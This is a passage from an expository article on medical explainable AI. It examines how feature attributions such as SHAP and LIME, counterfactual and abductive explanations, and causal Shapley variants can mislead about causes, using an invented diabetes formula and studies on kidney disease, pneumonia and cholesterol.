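- Some of the reference patients have values of the feature outside the range that the question is about.
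- The possible models include ones that can bend freely outside that range. Neural networks of moderate size generally qualify, but linear models don't.

Suppose a user must decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls near the patient's value. Call the chance of recognising a falling model the sensitivity and the chance of recognising a rising one the specificity, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

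specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and no way of interpreting the scores can beat that trade-off. The same limit applies to inferring whether the output responds to the feature at all, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

This is a worst-case result, and a model trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them about diagnosis. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but no better than guessing on the images.

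The paper also offers a way out, which is to fix the question first and then put it to the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to small changes in a feature, one can vary the feature and rerun the model. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, then n random reruns within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ Lδ)ⁿ

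and will never report an effect that isn't there. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five reruns are enough to detect it 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 reruns for a detection rate above 90%. That is still feasible for many models, and unlike an attribution, the result answers the question that the user asked.

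### Different explanations of the same prediction

Many people run several attribution methods and hope the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. The data scientists worried when the methods differed on the top features, their order or their signs, but not when only the numbers differed.

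The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, to the same predictions. For a neural network that assessed criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on text, which has more features to rank. But LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In 86% of their answers, practitioners in the same study either used an arbitrary rule to choose between methods or said they had no way to decide.

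In recent medical studies, agreement between explanation methods ranges from almost none to a perfect match among the top-ranked features. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance and found rank correlations no higher than 0.11. Some disagreement is expected, since permutation importance is based on a model's error over many patients, while SHAP and LIME explain single outputs. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. Logistic regression, the simplest model, had the least overlap, contrary to Krishna and colleagues' suggestion that disagreement grows with model complexity.

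In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods ranked the same three features highest: the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes and age. The paper treats this as strong evidence that these are the core predictors regardless of method. Their agreement is better evidence about the one model both methods were applied to, since rankings can change with the model, as they did in the heart attack study.

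Disagreement between methods doesn't prove that one has failed. SHAP and LIME rank the inputs of the diabetes formula in opposite orders, and neither ranking is wrong, because they measure different things. But a doctor who sees only one ranking usually can't tell what it measures.

### Stating what an explanation assumes

Two proposals from 2026 would make whoever supplies an explanation state how to read it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a doctor with a 43-year-old patient whose age has a SHAP value of −0.22 in a heart disease model. The doctor is likely to draw three conclusions:

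- Stability: similar patients have similar scores for age.
- Extrapolation: if 53-year-olds have a score of zero, this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- Monotonicity: if scores rise with age across patients, so does predicted risk.

Stability can hold only if the model's outputs don't change abruptly between similar patients. Extrapolation and monotonicity require the model to be at least approximately additive near this patient, meaning that its output is close to a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Günther and colleagues show a case in which the score for age rises with age while the patient's predicted risk falls. This can happen because changing the patient's age also changes the scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

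Their explanation card lets the doctor check this by plotting the SHAP values for age of the 50 most similar patients. It then reruns the model on each of these patients with different ages and draws a band from the smallest to the largest resulting change in output. If the band is narrow, the doctor can read the plot in the intuitive way, but a wide band is a warning that the plot doesn't describe how the prediction depends on age. The band adds information that the SHAP values lack because it comes from querying the model directly, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

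A card can't correct every misreading. The diabetes formula is perfectly additive, so its card would confirm all three conclusions, but a reader could still infer that large breakfasts prevent diabetes. Günther and colleagues limit their card to the doctor's understanding of the model and describe reading real-world relationships into SHAP values as a separate common mistake.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, because "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They trace the differences between methods to five choices. The three that matter most for tabular data are what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference the patient is compared with, and, for methods like LIME, which artificial cases count as nearby. The other two concern how some methods follow an output back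 through a neural network or along a path between two inputs.

Changing only the reference group can change the explanation for the patient with the large breakfast. Her interventional scores compared her with the whole population. Compared only with people who don't have diabetes, whose average output is 0.05, her glucose adds 0.327, her breakfast subtracts 0.327 and her sleep adds 0.049. The output is still 0.097, but the shares for glucose and breakfast now cancel exactly, so a doctor could see at once that the meal accounts for the entire raised reading. SHAP's formula works equally well with either reference group, so whoever runs the software chooses between them.

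## Why an important input need not be a cause of the disease

Glucose, breakfast and sleep are all important inputs to the diabetes formula, but none of them causes diabetes. Readers can check this against the equations that define the invented population. There are no such equations for real patients, and a list of important features looks the same whether the features cause the disease, result from it or are connected to it less directly.

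Epidemiologists draw causal connections as arrows, where A → B means that changing A would change B. For example, breakfast → glucose ← diabetes means that breakfast and diabetes both affect the glucose reading. Depending on how the arrows are arranged, a feature that doesn't cause the disease can get a high score, and a real cause can get a low score or the wrong sign.

### Features that the disease causes

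In reverse causation, the disease causes the feature. Short sleep is evidence of diabetes in the example only because diabetes shortens sleep. A drug that cured a patient's diabetes would lower her glucose by 40 units and lengthen her sleep by 0.8 hours, so the model's output would fall by about 0.68. But lengthening her sleep would not affect her diabetes, as the example of the sleeping pill showed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. Treating the behaviour may change a model's output, but the patient still has the condition.

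None of the importance scores described so far can show whether sleep affects diabetes or diabetes affects sleep. In a hypothetical second population, sleep determines each person's chance of diabetes, which is 30% for someone who sleeps 5.5 hours and 8% for someone who sleeps 7.5. The same percentages hold in the original population, where diabetes affects sleep, so the two populations can produce identical records. A model trained on either would have the same weights, and shuffling, retraining and SHAP would give the same scores. Yet persuading people to sleep two hours longer would prevent many cases of diabetes in the second population and none in the original.

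### A simulated kidney disease

Carriero and colleagues simulated patients with kidney disease to test how far importance scores can depart from causes. In their simulation, hypertension (high blood pressure), age and diabetes each raise the risk of the disease directly. Smoking raises it only by causing hypertension. Diabetes also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, which has no effect on the kidneys. Age and kidney disease both make a hospital stay more likely.

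The researchers then imagined a hospital that wants to diagnose kidney disease in its patients and records four features: smoking, hypertension, age and insulin prescription, but not diabetes. They trained a model on 20,000 simulated patients with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, and tested it on 100,000 new ones. Its AUROC was 0.80, which means that 80% of the time it gave a higher output to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. The predicted risks also matched the actual frequencies well, so the model was decent by the usual standards.

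The model's SHAP values were a poor guide to the causes of the disease. Insulin prescription ranked first and smoking last, and the model predicted lower risk for older patients than for younger ones.

Smoking ranked last because hypertension is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on the target (smoking → hypertension → kidney disease). Once the model has data on whether a patient has hypertension, data on whether the patient smokes adds little or nothing to the prediction. Smoking still harms the kidneys in this simulation, since fewer smokers would mean less hypertension and therefore less kidney disease.

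Insulin ranked first because diabetes is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the target (insulin ← diabetes → kidney disease). The model has no record of diabetes, so an insulin prescription is its best sign that a patient has it. Carriero and colleagues expect that insulin would probably lose its importance if the hospital recorded the diagnosis. A reader could conclude from the ranking that doctors should prescribe less insulin, which wouldn't protect anyone's kidneys and could seriously harm patients with diabetes.

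The result for age arises because hospital admission is a collider, a variable with two causes (age → admission ← kidney disease), and the model was trained only on people who had been admitted. As an invented example, suppose that 40 of 1,000 younger people (4%) and 100 of 1,000 older people (10%) have kidney disease. The hospital admits half of those with the disease, or 20 younger and 50 older patients. It also admits 40 younger and 200 older people without the disease. Among hospital patients, 20 out of 60 younger people (33%) and 50 out of 250 older people (20%) therefore have kidney disease. Older people are more often admitted for other reasons, so an older patient's admission is weaker evidence of kidney disease.

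The reversed sign for age is therefore an accurate description of the hospital's patients, and Carriero and colleagues point out that it could be worth keeping in a model meant for similar hospitals. In a general practice, it would probably make the predictions worse. This complicates the common practice of judging a model by whether its most important features make medical sense. A doctor who did this here might reject a useful model because of the sign for age, or stop trusting the evidence on smoking.

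Switching to a simpler model doesn't remove the problem. Medical papers often print all the coefficients of a regression in one table, usually the second, and epidemiologists call the mistake of reading each one as the effect of its variable the Table 2 fallacy. Suppose researchers studying the simulated population want to estimate the effect of hypertension, and include smoking in the regression to make the comparison fair. The coefficient for hypertension may then be a good estimate of its effect. The coefficient for smoking will be close to zero, because it excludes any effect through hypertension, and smoking has no other effect in this population. To estimate the full effect of smoking, the researchers would need a different regression that leaves hypertension out. Carriero and colleagues note that the necessary assumptions typically hold for at most one variable in a formula, such as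 the treatment under study.

### Features that only remove noise

Unlike insulin and age, breakfast isn't even associated with diabetes. As a suppressor, it helps the model only by correcting the glucose reading. Haufe and colleagues describe a more realistic example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model can interpret a reading better if it also has the patient's age. Age is then an important input, even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

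They reduce the problem to two small examples. In the simpler one, a feature X₂ is pure noise, unrelated to the target Y, and another feature is

X₁ = Y − X₂

The best linear model is X₁ + X₂, which equals Y exactly. Both weights are 1, so a ranking by weight makes the two features equally important, although X₂ alone gives no information about Y. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use nearly the same arithmetic and point out that the problem extends to common explanation methods. Haufe and colleagues also note that because the model's output equals Y, it too is unrelated to X₂, so it is unclear what it means for the model to "use" that feature.

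Their other example removes only part of the noise. The target Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Z + H₁ and X₂ = H₂

where H₁ and H₂ are noise terms with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. Only X₁ contains anything about the target. The best linear model nevertheless weights the two features in the proportion

weight of X₂ ÷ weight of X₁ = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

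If the correlation is 0.8 and H₁ varies twice as much as H₂, the useless-looking feature gets a weight 1.6 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign, and this ratio has no upper limit.

Haufe and colleagues therefore require that a method score a feature as important only if the feature is associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property. Permutation importance, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both common versions of SHAP lack it. In the diabetes example, only correlation and mutual information meet the requirement, because they give breakfast a score of zero. Standard checks of faithfulness, which measure how well an explanation matches what the model computes, don't detect the problem. Many of them test whether removing a highly rated feature makes the model worse. Removing a suppressor does make it worse, so an explanation that rates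 the suppressor highly passes the check.

The demand matters most when someone uses the scores to judge a model. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might see its high score and wrongly dismiss the model. A doctor who doesn't know this might conclude that age is a risk factor. Haufe and colleagues extend the argument to protected characteristics such as sex. A high score for sex could mean that a model treats men and women differently for no good reason, or that it uses sex to remove differences between them from another measurement. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Feature salience* for a watermark on an image, which can be important to a model because it predicts the target or only because it helps to cancel noise.

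A good reply to this is that the model does use suppressors. If the clinic stopped asking about breakfast, the retrained formula's squared error would rise by 0.020, about half of the original error. A score of zero would hide that. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to find the features "actually used by a model", and that a developer may need this to decide which features to drop. The score for breakfast correctly describes the formula, but a reader would be wrong to take it as a statement about diabetes.

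The demand also doesn't reliably identify causes. Sleep meets it because sleep is associated with diabetes, but sleep doesn't cause diabetes in the example. Taken literally, the demand rules out both joint pain and the rash in the exclusive-or example, although together they determine the diagnosis. Martin and Haufe accept that scoring features one at a time is not enough for this reason.

Suppressors are also connected with colliders. Glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes raise it. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the whole population, but among people with a glucose of 129, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes. Fixing the glucose reading has the same effect as looking only at hospital patients. In both cases, two causes of the same thing become associated because one makes the other less necessary as an explanation.

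A feature that raises the risk of a disease can receive a negative importance score. Martin and Haufe simulated patients whose body mass index (BMI) raises their risk of type 2 diabetes and also raises their blood sugar directly. The features were BMI, a fasting glucose reading and a measure of average blood sugar. On its own, a high BMI went with more diabetes, but its Shapley values, which the researchers calculated from the best available predictions of the disease, were mostly negative. Only a third of the weight in a Shapley value goes to the comparison that uses BMI alone. The rest goes to comparisons that already include one or both blood sugar measurements. Among patients with the same blood sugar, a high BMI makes diabetes less likely because it is another possible cause of that blood sugar level. A reader could easily conclude from the negative values that gaining weight protects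 against diabetes. The researchers found a milder version in real protein measurements, where one protein had a slight positive association with the target but mixed or negative Shapley values.

A recent study may contain a real suppressor. In *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression to predict calcium deposits in the coronary arteries of people aged 35 to 45. Pulse ranked fourth of 13 features by SHAP, behind age, sex and hypertension. But the median pulse was 79 beats per minute in people with deposits and 80 in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Smoking and drinking both ranked lower than pulse, although each was about twice as common among people with deposits.

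Sex may explain this. Men made up 87% of the people with deposits, and men tend to have a slower pulse than women. If a faster pulse goes with deposits among men and among women separately, the two tendencies could cancel out in the overall comparison. Pulse would then be informative only if the model also has the patient's sex. The study didn't test this. Li and colleagues warn that their SHAP ranking doesn't show causal effects, though they also suggest that pulse may reflect biological traits such as blood vessel stiffness and physical fitness.

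### Three changes for one patient

The table shows how three different changes would affect the patient who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate before her test.

| Change | Breakfast | Glucose | Sleep | Output | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 129 | 5.5 | 0.10 | No |
| Someone changes the breakfast entry to zero | 0 | 129 | 5.5 | 0.82 | No |
| She really skips breakfast | 0 | 85 | 5.5 | 0.10 | No |
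| She sleeps two hours longer | 110 | 129 | 7.5 | 0.03 | No |

Changing only the breakfast entry raises the output by about 72 percentage points. The changed record no longer describes this patient. It describes someone with a glucose of 129 who has not eaten, and the higher output is reasonable for that person because 129 is close to the average of 125 for people with diabetes who skip breakfast.

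If she actually skips breakfast, her glucose falls by 0.4 × 110 = 44 units. The missing breakfast adds 0.719 to the output and the lower glucose subtracts 0.719, so the output does not change. Eating a breakfast of a different size would not change her output or her health either.

More sleep does lower the output, because nothing else in her record would change with it in this population. This is the most misleading of the three results for a patient, because she could follow the advice and see a lower predicted risk at her next test without any change in the disease. The last column would also stay the same for a patient who has diabetes, since she would still have it after sleeping longer. The lower output might make it a little harder for her doctor to detect.

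### Doctors' decisions in the data

The best-known real case of a misleading feature comes from a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

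The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Intensive care was a mediator (asthma → intensive care → survival), so in a sense asthma did protect these patients, through doctors' response to it. But the project's aim was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A hospital that sent patients with asthma home because of their low predicted risk would have removed the treatment that made the risk low.

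The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the team decided not to use them on patients. It knew several ways to correct the asthma problem, such as retraining without those patients, but it couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive more intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. Logistic regression had the same problem, but the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it.

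Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating before editing the model.

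This case is partly a success for explanations. Someone noticed the asthma rule because it was readable, and an accurate but opaque model might have gone into use with the same fault. However, the rule didn't show why asthma appeared protective. Finding the reason required knowing what hospitals did with these patients. Whether the pattern needs correcting depends on what the model is for. In the talk slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the original model as good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

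Doctors' decisions can also enter the data through tests they don't order. In the pneumonia records, a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, usually meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy, so the model was using the doctors' impressions.

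Sepsis models can have the same problem. Doctors order blood cultures and start antibiotics when they already suspect sepsis. A model that receives these orders as features can look accurate partly because the orders reflect that suspicion, so its alerts may give doctors little new information. The blood culture order could correctly rank as the most important feature, even though ordering a culture doesn't cause sepsis. A hospital also can't rely on the order for early warning, because it appears only after someone has become worried.

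### A strong predictor that failed as a target

Even experienced researchers can mistake a predictor for a cause, as happened with HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol. People with higher HDL have fewer heart attacks, and doctors have long used it to estimate risk. If HDL itself protected the heart, raising it should prevent heart attacks. Drug companies developed several drugs that raised it substantially, but most failed to prevent heart attacks in large trials, and one, torcetrapib, increased deaths. Anacetrapib did modestly reduce heart attacks, but it also lowered harmful cholesterol, which probably accounts for the benefit.

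Genetic studies support the same conclusion. People inherit their gene variants more or less at random, so comparing people with and without an HDL-raising variant is somewhat like a trial that began at birth. Variants that raise HDL without much effect on other blood fats don't appear to lower the risk of heart attack. A likely reason for the original association is that low HDL often accompanies other problems, such as obesity and high levels of other fats in the blood.

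HDL can still be a useful input to a model that predicts heart attacks, and a high importance score for it could be correct. The trials tested whether changing HDL helps patients, which the score doesn't measure.

### Checking the scores against the literature

Some researchers compare a model's top features with published medical research to try to tell whether those features are causes. Le and Ton (2025), in *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care*, did this for 13 chronic diseases, including diabetes, stroke, depression and kidney disease. They used answers from 154,475 people in a US telephone health survey to train neural networks on 38 features, such as weight, exercise, smoking, education and employment. Most of the models had an accuracy between 65% and 75%. They then used SHAP on data from 500 people to find the three most influential features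 for each disease, and searched the literature for support.

They conclude that all of these features are "significant causes of their respective chronic diseases". That is much more than the evidence allows.

Employment was the top feature for eight of the 13 diseases. Le and Ton reasonably interpret it as a stand-in for age, which was not among the inputs. Its categories include student and retired, and 61% of retired people had high blood pressure, compared with 14% of students. They interpret marital status the same way, because widowed people tend to be older. To validate these features, they cite studies showing that the diseases become more common with age. But such studies support age as a risk factor and don't show that changing a person's employment or marital status would lower their risk.

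The researchers left general health, physical health and days of poor health out of the ranking because these were more likely to be consequences of disease than causes. Other features prone to reverse causation stayed in. Difficulty walking was the third most influential feature for stroke, although a stroke often causes it. Mental health ranked first for depressive disorder, which comes close to using the disease to predict itself. A routine check-up ranked third for high cholesterol. Le and Ton cite evidence that check-ups help people manage their cholesterol, but a simpler explanation is that people usually learn they have high cholesterol from a test.

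The table of top features also doesn't show whether higher values of a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. For example, it lists the number of days on which people drink alcohol as an influential feature for diabetes. Le and Ton cite a source on the dangers of excessive drinking, which would support this result only if the predicted risk rose with drinking. For alcohol and kidney disease, they cite a study whose title is about industrial chemicals called perfluoroalkyls. They also support the heart disease results with a finding that, as they report it, the disease is two to three times as common at ages 35 to 64 as at 65 to 94. That would be evidence against their claim that age raises the risk.

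*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* by Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) uses a more modest version of this reasoning. The researchers predicted live births from 7,773 cycles of fertility treatment, and the mother's age and the quality of the embryos had the highest SHAP scores. Because doctors already regard both as important, the researchers take the result as support for the view that the model's predictions are biologically plausible. That is fair, but an input can carry information that its name doesn't mention. The five-level score for embryo quality also encodes how many embryos the doctors transferred, so its importance doesn't reflect quality alone. The number of the treatment cycle ranked fourth, perhaps partly because women in later cycles have often had earlier ones fail.

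Agreement between a model's top features and the literature is some evidence that the model has learned familiar patterns and isn't relying on errors in the data. It is weak evidence about causes, because much of the literature reports the same kind of associations, often from similar surveys. Researchers are also likely to find support for almost any feature if they may reinterpret employment as age or having a personal doctor as income. A more demanding test would give reviewers a mix of high-ranking and low-ranking features without the scores and ask them to judge the published evidence for each. If the low-ranking features had as much support, the agreement for the top three would mean very little.

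## Asking what would change the output or the disease

Another way to explain a prediction is to ask what would have changed it. The answer depends on whether the change is made to the model's inputs or to the patient they describe.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states which changed inputs would have given a different output. Suppose a clinic flags everyone whose output from the diabetes formula is 0.5 or more. The patient with a glucose of 140, a 60-gram breakfast and six hours of sleep has an output of 0.59 and gets flagged. The software then looks for the nearest record that would escape the flag:

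minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 0.5

Here x is the patient's record and x′ is an altered copy. For a complicated model, the software must search many altered records, but for the diabetes formula a division is enough. The output has to fall by just over 0.087. Lowering the glucose entry by 5.3 units would achieve this, as would adding 13.4 grams to the breakfast entry or 2.7 hours to the sleep entry.

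Which of these is nearest depends on how the developers measure distance. The change to sleep is the smallest in raw units, but the change to glucose is the smallest in standard deviations (0.27, against 0.53 for breakfast and 2.6 for sleep).

Anyone can verify the guarantee by running the model on the altered record and seeing the flag disappear, but the guarantee doesn't cover what would happen if the patient changed. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) point out in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that several such methods assume the features are independent, which they rarely are. A larger breakfast would also raise the patient's glucose reading, so the output would stay at 0.59. Sleeping longer would remove the flag without curing any diabetes the patient has. A pill that briefly lowered blood sugar before the test would also remove the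 flag, possibly from someone who needs treatment.

Newer methods use a causal graph of the features to limit the search to changes that could occur together. That would eliminate the breakfast suggestion but not the sleep suggestion. A rejected loan applicant may be satisfied with any change that reverses the decision, but a patient wants to be healthy, and a lower output is useful only as evidence of better health.

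### Inputs that suffice for the output

One can also ask which inputs would have been enough for the same decision. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations for this. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of a patient's values that guarantees the decision, so that anyone who shares those values gets the same decision whatever their other values are. The usual way to find one is by elimination:

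1. Fix all of the patient's values.
2. Free one feature, and check whether any possible values of the freed features would change the decision.
3. If so, fix that feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
4. Go on to the next feature.

The woman who ate 110 grams of carbohydrate has an output of 0.097, so the clinic doesn't flag her. Suppose that sleep can range from 3 to 11 hours, breakfast from 0 to 150 grams and glucose from 60 to 300. If sleep is allowed to vary, the output never exceeds 0.18, so sleep doesn't need to be fixed. Letting breakfast or glucose vary could push the output above 0.5, so both stay fixed. Her glucose and breakfast together therefore guarantee the decision. Her short sleep had a positive share in both versions of SHAP, but no amount of sleep within the range could have changed the decision.

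"Minimal" means only that no feature can be removed from the set. Eliminating features in a different order may produce a different set, sometimes a smaller one. The second step also requires a proof about every possible record, which takes a lot of computation for large models. The proof even covers records that no patient could have, because this logical approach treats the inputs as independent (*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, 2025). The sets can therefore be larger than they would need to be if the proof covered only realistic records.

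ReX, a tool for images, relaxes the guarantee by replacing the pixels outside the explanation with a chosen masking value, such as black, instead of considering every value they could take. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) describes two stages. In the first, ReX divides the image into a few rectangles and runs the model with different combinations of them masked. A rectangle scores highly if it is enough for the original classification, alone or with few others. ReX divides the high-scoring rectangles further and repeats this until it has a ranking of pixels. In the second, it adds pixels in that order until the model gives the original classification from those pixels alone.

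The result is a set of pixels that is sufficient against that background, though not necessarily the smallest such set. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) acknowledges that finding the smallest is computationally infeasible, and that nearly all the masked images are unlike anything the model was trained on. *3D ReX* (2025), which extends the tool to three-dimensional brain scans, notes that the choice of masking value is also unsettled. A stricter variant looks for pixels that are sufficient alone and whose removal changes the classification. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses both kinds of pixel set to build altered medical images, and reports that the stricter sets are generally larger.

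*MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) tested ReX on brain scans in which a model had correctly detected a tumour. It compared the pixels chosen by five methods with a radiologist's outline of the tumour, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. ReX averaged 0.42, compared with 0.33 for Grad-CAM (a common method that uses a network's internal signals), 0.27 for SHAP and 0.16 for LIME. All the methods ran mostly on default settings, and the team included a developer of ReX.

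Overlap with the tumour is also an imperfect test, because a model doesn't always use the tumour. In one scan shown in CHAI, the model's classification was correct, but ReX highlighted the patient's eyeball. If the model did rely on the eyeball, ReX was right about the model, but the overlap measure would count that as a failure. CHAI calls ReX causal because it identifies what is sufficient to make the model give its classification, which is different from identifying what caused the tumour.

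### Setting the other features instead of observing them

The methods so far can work without any knowledge of what causes what in patients. Martin and Haufe add such knowledge in cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley. It scores features by what they reveal about the disease rather than by their effect on one model's output, and it makes one change to the usual formula. An ordinary Shapley value measures how much a feature changes the prediction after someone has observed certain other features, the context. In cc-Shapley, someone has set the context from outside:

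contribution of feature j in context K = E[Y | xⱼ, do(K)] − E[Y | do(K)]

E[Y | …] is the probability of disease given what follows the bar, and do(K) means that an intervention has set the features in K to the patient's values. A feature's share is the average of its contributions over all contexts, with the usual Shapley weights. The calculation needs a causal graph and an equation for each variable, which researchers can estimate from data once they have the graph:

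1. Choose a context, such as glucose.
2. Simulate patients whose glucose is drawn at random, regardless of their breakfast or disease. Everything else follows its usual equation.
3. Train one model to predict the disease from the context alone, and another to predict it from the context and the feature of interest.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second. Repeat for the other contexts and average.

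If a doctor observes a glucose of 129 in the woman who ate the large breakfast, knowing about the meal makes diabetes less likely, because the meal could explain the reading. But if someone sets her glucose to 129, neither the meal nor the disease has affected it, so knowing about the meal doesn't change the probability of diabetes. The same is true in every other context, so breakfast's share is 0.

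Sleep still receives credit, with a contribution of +0.148, because observing a night of 5.5 hours on its own raises the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.298. Setting glucose or breakfast from outside affects neither sleep nor diabetes, so the contribution is the same in all four contexts. Sleep and diabetes are associated because diabetes shortens sleep, not because of a collider effect. The formula treats sleep as observed rather than set, so this association counts in full.

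A glucose of 129 contributes nothing by itself, because it lies halfway between the averages for healthy people (109) and people with diabetes (149). When breakfast is set to 110 grams, a glucose of 129 is exactly the healthy average, so it almost rules out diabetes and contributes −0.15. The contexts that include breakfast have a total weight of one half, so glucose gets half of −0.15, or −0.075.

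These shares add up to +0.07, but her three measurements together lower the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to almost zero. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values, unlike ordinary Shapley values, generally don't add up to the total change in the prediction. A doctor who added them up here would conclude that the evidence points towards diabetes.

So cc-Shapley removes collider bias, but it doesn't measure causal effects. A related method, do-Shapley, by Jung and others, comes closer by also setting the feature of interest. Martin and Haufe show that do-Shapley gives zero to both breakfast and glucose, and by the same reasoning it gives zero to sleep. These zeros correctly describe what causes diabetes in this population, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are evidence of diabetes, so Martin and Haufe leave the feature of interest as an observation.

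Their tests support the narrower claim. The researchers generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and compared one feature's coefficient with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient greatly, but setting it did not change the coefficient. In their simulation of body mass index and diabetes, the misleading negative values became positive. The slight positive association in the protein data also remained, although for that test they took the causal graph from earlier research.

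### Letting effects follow their causes

Two older methods apply causal knowledge to a model's output. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value of a set of known features K as

v(K) = E[f(X) | do(X_K = x_K)]

Causal Shapley values resemble interventional SHAP, except that the unknown features respond to the intervention as they would in the world. Setting the woman's breakfast to 110 grams raises her expected glucose by 20 units. Each feature's share is the sum of a direct effect, through its own entry in the model, and an indirect effect, through other features. Breakfast has a direct effect of −0.327, as in interventional SHAP, and an indirect effect of +0.163, because its influence on glucose counts in the half of the orders where glucose is still unknown. Its total share is −0.163. Martin and Haufe likewise found that causal Shapley values gave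 breakfast a misleading negative score in their two-feature version.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional averages but uses only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. For this patient, that leaves the three orders in which breakfast comes before glucose, and breakfast contributes nothing in any of them.

| Method | Glucose | Breakfast | Sleep |
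|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | +0.229 | −0.327 | +0.045 |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.033 | −0.123 | +0.103 |
| Causal Shapley | +0.065 | −0.163 | +0.045 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | −0.164 | 0 | +0.111 |
| cc-Shapley (for the disease itself) | −0.075 | 0 | +0.148 |

Every method gives sleep a positive share, although sleep has no effect on diabetes in this population.

Causal Shapley values are more useful when the features cause the outcome. In the simulated kidney disease, for example, they could give smoking credit for its indirect effect through hypertension. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses only the second of two correlated features. Causal Shapley values give the first feature part of the credit if it causes the second, but none if a hidden common cause explains the correlation. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores in both cases.

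Their test on real data used bicycle rentals in Washington. On one day in October 2012 and another that December, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional SHAP explained both predictions almost entirely by temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature, so the explanation could reflect that 13 degrees is mild for December and cool for October.

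Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it was placed before features such as occupation and marital status and was credited with the information it carried about them. They also trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. When the asymmetric calculation placed earlier steps first, importance fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, whereas ordinary Shapley values stayed within a factor of ten throughout. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot of continuous brain activity, so the early steps ranked highest only because they came first, but a doctor could misread the ranking as a sign that the beginning of the recording is special.

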